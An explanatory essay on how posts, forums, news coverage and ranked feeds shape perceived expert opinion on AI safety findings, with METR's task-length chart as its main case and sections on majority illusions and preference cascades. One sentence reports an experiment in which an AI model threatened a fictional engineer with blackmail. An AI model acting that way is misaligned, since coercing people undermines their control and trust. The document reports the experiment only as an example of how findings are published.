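# How online discussion shapes what people think AI safety research has found

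## How AI safety findings are published and discussed

AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes technical controls, organisational processes and governance standards in the field. Alignment is the narrower technical problem of keeping a very capable system's goals and behaviour compatible with human values, even when someone is trying to make it fail. Typical studies test whether a model will deceive its operators, help an attacker or carry out long projects without supervision.

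Researchers disagree about what many AI safety studies show. Few people outside the field read the studies themselves. Most form their idea of what experts have found from posts, videos and news stories. So it matters whether a few very active or widely followed people can make a disputed result look settled or discredited.

### The forms a finding takes

An AI safety finding is a published result or measurement that is relevant to whether AI systems are or could become dangerous. A finding is contested when competent researchers dispute its method or meaning.

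Many findings first appear as preprints, papers posted publicly before peer review. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, acknowledges that it therefore leaves out a significant part of the field. Researchers usually skip review to publish faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Unreviewed preprints also reach government. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US federal agencies. Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, a share that will probably rise because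 many were recent.

Unreviewed papers can still be careful. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. This is weak evidence, since it comes from ten papers and one coder. Still, it is plausible that papers usually include the caveats, and that people usually start arguing about a paper before anyone has independently checked it.

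Companies publish findings too, in blog posts and in system cards, which are developers' own reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's much-discussed blackmail experiment, in which a model threatened a fictional engineer, first appeared in a system card. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, that methods lacked a common standard, and that results were often too vague to inform policy. Blog posts are harder to classify. *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies* included a series of informal Anthropic updates in its count of papers because the company's website called them a paper.

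Evaluators test models they did not build. The UK government runs one, the AI Security Institute. Another, METR, is a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley. It is funded mainly by philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no cash, from the large AI companies.

### From release to an official document

On 19 March 2025, METR published its best-known result, a measurement of how fast AI agents were improving at long tasks. METR had assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded or estimated how long skilled people needed for each. It then gave AI models the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model relating its success rate to the time people needed. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Across models released over six years, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months.

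This finding comes with several qualifications. The tasks mostly involved software and research, and the model fails half the time on tasks of the stated length. That length is how long the work takes a human, and the model usually works much faster. The estimates are also rough. In a note that METR (2026) published, one of the study's main authors pointed out that the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, about 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

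A finding can lose its qualifications as early as the researchers' own announcement. METR released the study with a blog post and a thread on X. The blog summary refers to "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" without mentioning the 50% success rate, and it uses the word "software" only in its closing forecast. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the technical report as mostly responsible but complain that the blog and tweets dropped its nuance. Their complaint is fair about the 50% but only about half fair about "software", because the summary does include the word in its forecast.

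Quote-posts, which are reposts with the poster's own comment on top, come next. A large account can show a chart to far more people than its authors can, and add a new interpretation. Marcus and Davis describe people predicting that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive work lasting over an hour. They saw no tweets in which the poster considered that a result about software might not hold elsewhere, though they don't say how many tweets they saw. Advocacy groups were just as quick to respond. A day after the release, the Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025) ran the heading "AI Autonomy is Doubling Fast" above text that did give the 50% figure.

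Forum critiques appear more slowly and tend to restore qualifications. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a test of simple computer chores that take people a median of under two minutes. People scored about 73% and the best AI systems of the time a little over 40%, which is hard to reconcile with a one-hour horizon for tasks in general. METR's follow-up found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, but fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software. Other critics questioned the data. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that METR had around three human timings per task, from people recruited largely through its staff's contacts and paid by the hour. The reply in the METR note is that any one model's horizon is imprecise, but the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so moderate timing errors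 barely change the doubling time. That defence is weaker if the errors grow with task length, as Witkin suspects, and METR acknowledges in the note that most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

News stories reach people who don't see the research or the online discussion of it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, is about METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It quotes critics and explains that the chart covers only programming and AI research. But it also says that the tasks agents could complete "reliably" were doubling in length, although METR's threshold is a 50% success rate. The story describes optimists, people worried about catastrophe and chief executives each interpreting the chart in the way that suited them. Sceptics did the same with another METR study, a randomised trial in which developers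 using AI tools believed they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower. Many took the result as proof that AI was overhyped. In an early 2026 follow-up, METR estimated a speedup of about 20%.

By then the chart had already reached the White House. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the Council of Economic Advisers, reported that the length of tasks AI can successfully complete was "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years". That sentence leaves out both software and the 50% success rate, although the title of the accompanying chart includes them. The report did warn, just before, that agents struggled with long sequences of actions. Its footnote cites METR's blog post directly, and an official who had read only the post's summary could have written the same sentence, so the omissions need not have come from discussion on X.

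Many findings skip the public stages. In the House of Lords in January 2026, a minister cited the AI Security Institute's report of a sharp rise in AI capabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A peer quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* passed on Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign run with AI agents.

### Where people discuss findings

Most researchers first hear of a new result on X, formerly Twitter. Adam Gleave, founder of the research group FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers there before the conference opens. Posts are short, images spread easily, and the default feed favours whatever is likely to draw likes, replies and reposts. Bluesky has a similar design but fewer users, many of whom left X for political reasons. Posts about AI there lean strongly negative, so users of the two sites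 can react quite differently to the same study.

LessWrong, a forum with long posts and comment threads, grew out of the rationalist movement, a community interested in improving reasoning. Many alignment researchers publish there first. Its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits members only once existing members trust their work. Critics can reply within hours and in technical detail, which few journals can match. But the readers are a self-selected group, and nobody is obliged to review anything. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel argue that forums and preprint servers sacrifice quality certification for speed, and that trends and hype can decide which work gets scrutiny. Their remedy is a journal that pays its reviewers and publishes a reviewer's guide to each paper's caveats.

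Newsletter writers have room to correct a misreading at length, but the correction may reach fewer people than the chart it corrects. When the journalist Derek Thompson set out the main misunderstandings of METR's graph, only paying subscribers could read the full analysis. YouTube reaches a broader public than newsletters do. The website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown presents METR's studies in METR's own summary wording, so it also omits whatever the summary leaves out.

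### The main camps

Some people expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe by default. They think current training methods will not reliably give a system the aims its makers intended if it is much more capable than humans, that competition will push companies to build such a system anyway, and that the first serious failure could be irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, is the best-known of them. Many who hold this view want an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

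Others take the danger seriously but expect it to be manageable. They see alignment as a hard engineering problem and misuse as a hard policy problem, and they expect testing, safeguards, regulation and steady work to solve both. This view is common among safety staff at AI companies and evaluators, who need measurements like METR's to know how much time they have.

A third group gives priority to present harms such as biased decisions, exploited workers and environmental damage. These harms already have identifiable victims, and people in this group object that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from them. Many also doubt that language models are on a path to human-level intelligence, so rapid improvement on software tasks does little to change their views.

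Some people think that risk claims serve company interests. A warning that a product might be catastrophically powerful also advertises its power and presents the company as the responsible one. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". Testimony in the same article seems to point the other way. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing papers for unflattering implications, and a former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. One company could both promote risk claims and screen out unflattering findings, since talk of distant danger harms it less than a specific embarrassing result. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* instead directs suspicion at the safety movement, arguing that journalists repeat warnings of doom without mentioning the few wealthy donors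 behind many of the organisations that issue them.

Funding is a reason to look harder for bias, but it can't show that a measurement is wrong. Transformer has published sharp criticism of AI safety work, even though its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest philanthropic backer of that work. The camps also overlap. Someone can worry about both biased hiring software and losing control of AI. Many people who argue about these findings, including enthusiasts who want AI built faster, belong to none of the four camps.

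### Apparent consensus and surveyed opinion

People arguing about a contested finding often conflate whether it is correct, what experts think of it, and what experts seem to think of it. Whether METR's doubling time is correct depends on its tasks, timings and statistics. Learning what experts think of it means choosing a defined group and asking them. Surveyed opinion is the share of those asked who state a given view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) took a similar approach, asking each participant a standard list of questions about human-level AI and existential catastrophe.

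Apparent consensus is the share of experts who seem to hold a view, judged from what an observer happens to see. Someone scrolling through X in the spring of 2025 might have seen METR's chart dozens of times, with excited comments and few doubts, and reasonably guessed that experts accepted it. But experts with mild reservations may simply not have posted, and a network effect called the majority illusion can make a rare view look common. Marcus and Davis report that no tweet they saw raised the problem of generalising beyond software. This is evidence about apparent consensus, and a survey might still have found the reservation widespread.

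An authoritative summary would help outsiders, but AI has no settled source for one. Tran and colleagues list the lack of a single body that can form expert consensus among the difficulties of regulating AI. The closest substitute is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel. The report synthesizes evidence rather than counting opinions, and it draws on contested findings as well as settled ones. According to Fox in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart is a key reference for the report.

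A vocal minority is a small share of a group that produces most of the group's visible statements, and it can be right. Until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. The people who kept writing about it were few and loud. Many computer science students now study it. Their interest doesn't prove the early forecasts of catastrophe, but an outsider who had dismissed the topic because few experts backed it would have missed a problem that the field now works on. A vocal minority can also hold any view. A few prolific forecasters could make METR's chart look like settled proof that human-level AI is close, or a few prolific critics could make it look worthless.

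## How a minority can look like a majority

A few people who post often can dominate a discussion without persuading anyone. How much they dominate it depends on how many people share their view, how much more they post than everyone else, and how many people see each post.

### Unequal posting and reach

Suppose a share $p$ of researchers hold some view about a contested finding. They post about it $r$ times as often as other researchers, and each of their posts reaches $m$ times as many readers. Their share of what readers see is then

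$$\frac{prm}{prm + 1 - p}$$

The numerator is the minority's output, weighted by reach. The denominator adds everyone else's, with their posting rate and reach both set to 1.

In an invented example, ten of 100 researchers think a finding is worthless. Each of the ten posts about it 20 times a month, and each of the other ninety posts once. The ten therefore write 200 of the 290 posts, or 69%. If their posts also get twice the reach, perhaps because larger accounts repost them, they account for 82% of views.

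The real odds of meeting a holder of the view are 1 to 9, and multiplying by $rm = 20$ gives visible odds of 20 to 9. Because posting and reach are multiplied together, someone who rarely posts but has a very large following can have the same effect as someone who posts all day. A 10% minority fills half the feed once $rm$ reaches 9. A 1% minority needs 99, but an account with 100,000 followers has 200 times as many as one with 500. Since $r$ is an average, a single person can also account for most of the posting. Nine people who post once and a tenth who posts 191 times produce 200 posts, the same as ten people who post 20 times each.

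Working backwards from the feed to the group's size is harder, because a reader sees the 69% but not $r$ or $m$. The same feed could come from a 10% minority with $rm = 20$, a 31% minority with $rm = 5$, or a 69% majority who post like everybody else.

Counting people instead of posts helps, but a reader who sees only some of the posts will still overestimate the size of the minority. In a random tenth of the 290 posts, about 20 will come from the minority and 9 from everyone else. The reader will see nearly all of the ten people in the minority at least once, but only about nine of the other ninety, so the discussion will look evenly split.

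### The majority illusion

The formula treats a feed as a random draw from everything posted. In practice, people mostly see posts from accounts they follow, and some accounts have far more followers than others. On average, a person's friends have more friends than the person does, because popular people appear on many friend lists. Network scientists call this the friendship paradox. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) points out that it disappears when everyone has the same number of friends.

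Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) showed in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* that if the well-connected people in a social network hold a rare view, many others will find that most of their contacts hold it.

A network of ten researchers is enough to show how a minority view can look like a majority view. Researchers A and B each know all eight of the others, who are numbered 1 to 8. Each of those eight knows A, B and one other person among the eight. Two of the ten researchers hold a certain view. The table compares what each researcher sees when those two are A and B with what each sees when they are 1 and 3.

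| Researcher | Contacts | Contacts with the view, if A and B hold it | Contacts with the view, if 1 and 3 hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 to 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| B | 1 to 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 1 | A, B, 2 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | A, B, 1 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | A, B, 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | A, B, 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | A, B and one colleague | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

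The connections and the number of people who hold the view are the same in both cases, but when A and B hold it, eight of the ten researchers see it in two-thirds of their contacts, while nobody sees it in a majority of their contacts when 1 and 3 hold it. The review *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) describes a measure of this distortion, which is the minority's share of a person's contacts divided by its share of the whole network. A value of 1 means no bias. For the eight researchers, it is 0.67 divided by 0.2, or about 3.3.

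The figure is so high for two reasons. First, A and B have more contacts than average, so they are 20% of the people but fill 16 of the 40 places on contact lists, or 40%. In general, someone with $k$ contacts appears on lists $k/\langle k\rangle$ times as often as an average member, where $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of contacts. For A and B, this is 8/4, or twice as often. Second, A and B connect only to people with few other contacts, so they make up most of what those people see.

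Lerman and colleagues found the same influences in simulated networks of 10,000 people. The illusion grew stronger when the view was more concentrated among well-connected people, when connections were more unequal, and when well-connected people had more links to poorly connected ones. In the most unequal networks, a view held by only 5% of people could look like the majority view to 60 to 80%. In a real network of political blogs, a view held by 20% could look like the majority view to 60 to 70%. The effect also appeared among mutual followers on the news-sharing site Digg. It was weaker among physicists who had coauthored papers, where well-connected people tend to connect to each other.

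But the researchers placed the "view" on these networks themselves, swapping it between members until the best-connected ones had it. The results show how much distortion a network allows, but not that any real opinion was distributed that way. The same goes for *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024), in which 8 of the 34 members of a karate club are assigned a trait, and all but two of the other members then find it in at least half of their friends. The physicists are perhaps the most relevant case. AI researchers who mostly hear from one another may get a fairer picture of their field than outsiders who follow a few of its best-known members.

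*On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) notes that in some networks the majority illusion can never affect most members, while in others it can affect all of them at once. It is difficult to tell which kind a given network is. According to *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026), deciding whether some placement of opinions would mislead a given share of members is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every network. If the opinions are already known, one can simply count the members who are misled.

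A minority view that looks like a majority view can also become one. Suppose each researcher in the table adopts any view that more than half of their contacts hold. If A and B start with the view, all eight others adopt it in a single step, but if 1 and 3 start with it, nobody else does. Experiments on perceived consensus can test whether people really treat their contacts as a sample of expert opinion.

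### Fifty accounts and one source

Even when many people really do agree on a finding, their number is weak evidence that it is correct. If fifty accounts repeat one source, they also repeat any mistakes in it.

Averaging $n$ independent judgements divides the variance of the error by $n$, which is why a second opinion is worth having. When the errors have a correlation of $c$ between each pair, the variance falls only to $[1 + (n-1)c]/n$ of its original value. One can then ask how many independent judgements would have done as well. The answer, which *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives in this way, is

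$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

With $n = 50$ and $c = 0.5$, this comes to 50/25.5, or about two independent opinions. Adding accounts barely raises that number, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/c$. Even five thousand accounts would count as slightly less than two. At $c = 0.1$, fifty accounts count as about eight and a half, and the limit is ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for estimates with normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low". At the extreme, *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that exact copies of an expert are no more accurate than the one expert.

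*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) explains correlation between votes in terms of copying. Each voter follows an opinion leader with probability $\pi$ and otherwise uses their own judgement, and the leader is exactly as competent as the voters. Copying makes two votes agree only when both voters follow the leader. This happens with probability $\pi^2$, which is also the correlation between their votes. A correlation of $c = 0.5$ therefore means that each voter follows the leader about 71% of the time. Even if voters follow the leader only half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and fifty of them count as fewer than four independent voters.

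Unanimity suffers too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, they will all be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 they are all wrong about once in 66, and nothing in their answers reveals it. (The correlation there is between hidden variables behind the answers, so it can't go straight into the formula above.)

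The "two opinions" figure is an average that can hide large differences between questions. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes a group whose members all copy one judgement on some questions and judge independently on the rest. If they copy on half of all questions, every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and the formula gives two opinions. But on any particular question, a group of fifty has either one independent opinion or fifty. For someone assessing a particular finding, knowing which case applies is more useful than knowing the average.

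It's also easy to misapply the formula to the question of how many people hold a view. If one paper persuaded fifty researchers, all fifty hold the view, and a survey should count them all. But their agreement is weaker evidence that the paper is right than if they had reached the view independently. How much weaker depends on what they checked. If fifty statisticians each worked through METR's curve-fitting, their agreement would be good evidence that the fitting was sound, but almost no evidence that the human task timings were accurate, because all fifty would have relied on the same timings.

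### Silence and misjudged opinion

In all these examples, people say what they think, though some do so much more often than others. In practice, many people say nothing, some because of what they suppose everyone else thinks.

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that silence of this kind reinforces itself. In her theory, the spiral of silence, people fear isolation and keep track of which opinions seem to be gaining support. Those who feel outnumbered go quiet, which makes their opinion look rarer than it is, so more people who share it go quiet too. The theory came out of her research on the West German election of 1965. The two main parties had about equal support for months, while a growing share of people expected one of them to win. In the last days, 3 to 4% of voters shifted towards that side.

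In the visibility formula, the spiral increases $r$. Suppose the ninety researchers in the first example see that 69% of the feed is against them, and half of them stop posting. The minority now posts 40 times as often per head as the majority, and its share of the feed rises to 82%, just as if its reach had doubled. If the number still posting in the majority halves again, the minority's share rises to 90%. The spiral can stop well before the whole majority falls silent, since Noelle-Neumann allowed for a hard core who speak regardless.

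Scholars still dispute whether fear of isolation keeps people quiet. A researcher might ignore a thread about METR's chart because a proper reply would take an afternoon, but readers of the thread can't distinguish this from fear. The difference matters to anyone who wants these researchers to speak, because a promise of anonymity doesn't help people who are just busy.

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most other members think. The spiral of silence can produce it, and so can the majority illusion, which doesn't require anyone to be afraid. For example, when economists surveyed about 1,500 young married men in Saudi Arabia, 82% supported women working outside the home, but 92% underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the real level of support were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, so the mistaken belief had been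 discouraging behaviour that most of the men privately approved of.

People can also go further than silence and claim to hold a view they reject, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. An AI researcher who privately thinks a celebrated result is weak but praises it in front of colleagues is falsifying a preference, while one who changes the subject is only staying silent. Praise distorts the apparent consensus more than silence does, because it adds a visible voice to the other side as well as removing one from the researcher's own.

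### Preference cascades

Hidden views can come out very quickly. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including many who led them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. As late as spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah could be overthrown.

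In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference between the government and the opposition, and chooses which preference to express in public. The social rewards for siding with a camp grow with its size. Misrepresenting one's real view causes psychological discomfort, which grows with the gap between the private and public views. Each person therefore has a threshold, which is how large the opposition must appear before they would openly join it. People who dislike the government most have the lowest thresholds.

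In one of Kuran's worked examples, nobody opposes the government in public at first. If people come to expect that 15% will oppose it, too few find it worthwhile to join, and open opposition falls back to zero. If they expect a little over 20%, those with the strongest objections oppose it openly. That raises the total and leads people with milder objections to join, until everyone publicly supports the opposition. People's expectations of one another change during this process, but their private preferences stay fixed.

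This is a preference cascade, and it complicates the earlier discussion of loud minorities. In Kuran's model, a sudden rush of agreement on X brings out opinions that people already had, though it can look like fashion or coordination. The calm beforehand misled observers. *Now out of Never* (1991) gives the same explanation for the East European revolutions of 1989. People hid their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of a successful uprising.

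Similarly, most AI safety specialists might privately doubt a famous benchmark but assume that their colleagues trust it. If a respected researcher then published a criticism, two hundred others might say within a week that they had always thought the same. An observer looking for vocal minorities would probably dismiss this as a pile-on, even though most specialists share the critics' doubts.

The size of a wave is nevertheless a poor guide to how many people held the view beforehand. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, recount an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In a group of 100, one person will act alone, another will act once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up joining. If the person who needs one predecessor is replaced by someone who needs two, the instigator acts and nobody follows. An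 observer would think the first group was unanimous and the second had a lone eccentric, even though the other 99 people are almost exactly as willing to act in both.

That fragility comes partly from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people deviate occasionally, with an average error rate of about 3%, most of the unpredictability vanished, because a chance action could bridge the gap. These deviations can also start collective action without an instigator. *When do institutions suddenly collapse* uses computer simulations of Kuran's account to examine which conditions make political preference cascades more or less likely, and describes such cascades as possible but rare.

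Kuran also gives reasons to distrust a wave of opinion after it has succeeded. The model weights people by influence, so a small but powerful share of the population can carry out a revolution. Once the new side dominates, its opponents have the same reason to hide their views that its supporters had before, so the unanimous result in Kuran's model includes people who privately prefer the old order. If everyone in a feed suddenly rejects a benchmark, some researchers there may still think it is fine.

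### Telling a manufactured majority from a revealed one

Here, a manufactured majority is one that exists only in what people see, whether or not anyone meant to create it. A majority is revealed if most of the group already held the view and have now said so. A wave of agreement can also arise because the first posts made a good argument that changed people's minds. Anonymous surveys of the same defined group before and after the wave, supplemented by a count of how many different people posted, would distinguish these cases fairly well.

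| What happened | People posting | Support in a survey before | Support in a survey after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few people posted a great deal | Few | Minority | Minority |
| Many joined in against their private judgement | Many | Minority | Minority |
| The posts persuaded people | Many | Minority | Majority |
| People voiced a view they already held | Many | Majority | Majority |

Researchers who survey people only after a wave of online discussion can't tell whether it changed people's minds or made them willing to share views they already held. Surveying people beforehand is difficult because nobody knows which finding will set off a wave. Even in an anonymous survey, people may hide their views if they suspect that someone could identify their answers. A list experiment avoids this second problem. Researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other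 half the same four plus the sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but no individual has revealed an answer. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, so the method needs a large sample, and some specialist fields in AI safety may be too small to supply one.

Without a survey, the quickest check is to remove the most active accounts and see what is left. In the version of the first example where one person posts 191 times, removing that person cuts the minority's share of posts from 69% to 9%. If two hundred people have each posted once or twice, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The check works well when a few accounts post heavily, but it can't detect people who went along with a view to fit in, because there are many of them too.

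The reasons people give are also evidence of whether they formed a view independently. Researchers who reached a doubt separately will tend to have different grounds for it, such as a flaw in the data or a failed attempt to reproduce the result. When hundreds of posts share one screenshot and one phrase, they are probably not independent. But people who have long held a view may also adopt the wording of someone who expressed it well, and everyone who signs an open letter endorses the same text. Varied reasons are therefore stronger evidence that a majority already existed than shared wording is that one was manufactured.

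A dated record, such as a sceptical referee report or an email from the year before, can show that its author held the view when it was unpopular. Recollections are much less reliable. Kuran observes that after a revolution people exaggerate how early they turned against the old order, because it is then prudent to have done so. Researchers have a similar incentive to say they always doubted a discredited finding.

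## Experiments on feeds and perceived agreement

A few vocal people can make a finding look settled only if readers see a disproportionate number of their posts and then treat those posts as a fair sample of opinion. The calculations behind perceived majorities assume that both happen. Researchers can test these assumptions by changing one group's feed, leaving another's alone and comparing what people see and believe. The main experiments concern American party politics, so applying them to an argument about an AI paper takes some guesswork.

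### What ranking adds to a feed

Engagement ranking favours posts likely to draw a reaction, which raises their reach $m$ in the visibility formula at the expense of other posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured which posts gained on Twitter. The study recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all these tweets in random order.

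The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other party, each by 0.24, and they left readers feeling slightly worse about that party, by 0.17. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. These results only partly support the argument that ranking gives people what they want. Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own ratings. The top ten then contained less partisanship and hostility, but mostly because tweets from the other side dropped out. An AI enthusiast who filtered a feed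 this way might see fewer insults but also fewer posts from sceptics.

Ranking also favours posts that are already popular. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in X's ranked and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. This gap probably overstates how strongly the ranking favours popular posts, because posts shown to more people get more likes. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked feed, while political activists supplied 22% and 27% respectively. If AI news follows the same pattern, people who use the ranked feed will hear about new papers from reporters less often.

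Arguing with a post may spread it further. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes a researcher who sees some evidence that the ranking algorithm learns more from replies than from more common kinds of engagement. If so, a safety researcher who replies to correct a misreading of a paper could help the misreading reach more people.

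### Effects on people's own opinions

Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether X's ranking changes users' political attitudes. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved answers about policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president fell by 7.4 percentage points. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties showed no detectable change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

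The researchers' explanation is that people who switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists it showed them, and that people keep following accounts after the ranking is off. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect from switching ranking off. However, only about a quarter of the researchers' participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. They were somewhat older and better educated than the rest, and may also have differed in ways nobody measured. If the explanation is right, a single burst of discussion could have lasting effects. Someone who started following a commentator during the excitement over METR's chart would keep seeing that commentator's opinion of later papers.

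Other experiments change how people see particular posts and leave the rest of the ranking alone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment, run on X with 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. For seven days, a browser extension either moved posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes lower in people's feeds or added more of them. People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

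Both 95% confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees of warming and 0.17 to 4.79 of cooling). The effects were about equally large even though exposure fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by only 23% in the other. The extra posts may have had a stronger effect because they all came from the participant's own side, or the similarity may be chance. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Reposting, liking and time spent on X did not change significantly.

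*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was the largest of these experiments and found the smallest effect. It altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election, using five alternative rankings. Two promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, two added political posts that might appeal to both sides or upset stereotypes, and one added news from credible outlets. Across all five rankings combined, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. News knowledge, well-being and empathy for the other side did not change detectably. Nor did beliefs about how much support there was for partisan violence, the reported outcome closest to perceived agreement. The browser extension used in the experiment couldn't alter phone apps, so participants still saw ordinary feeds there, which probably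 diluted the effects.

Ranking could still have a larger effect on opinions about an AI paper, because hardly anyone has a firm view of a preprint that came out last week, whereas many people have been loyal to a party for years. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on current events shifted but party loyalty did not, which fits this distinction.

### Effects on perceived opinion

A feed can change what people think others believe without changing what they believe themselves. The best field evidence comes from an experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how a team led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted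 engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post exceptionally often. The team surveyed participants every week.

After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts than people with the chronological one, according to *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article in Kellogg Insight, from Northwestern's business school. The engagement-feed group also overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. The second result is the most relevant to AI, because changing only the feed gave people a less accurate idea of what others felt.

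The two accounts contradict each other about another result. The university's release quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", meaning that they thought others were more tolerant than they really were. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought others were less tolerant than they really were. The second version is probably correct, because the release calls the direction unexpected and Brady's earlier theory was that seeing more extreme content makes people think others accept it. Brady suggests to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often come with angry replies, from which readers infer disapproval.

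If readers judge agreement partly from replies, counting posts is a poor way to predict what they will conclude. Suppose a widely shared post claims that a safety paper proves catastrophe is near, and most of the replies ridicule it. The claim would be highly visible, but readers might decide that experts reject it. The visibility formula can account for this only if the replies count as posts for the other side.

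At least one paper about AI has already left out the direction of the effect. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) cites the university's release for the finding that engagement ranking reduced users' ability to perceive social norms accurately. That is true on either account, but anyone who read only that sentence would probably assume that seeing toxic posts made people think toxicity was normal.

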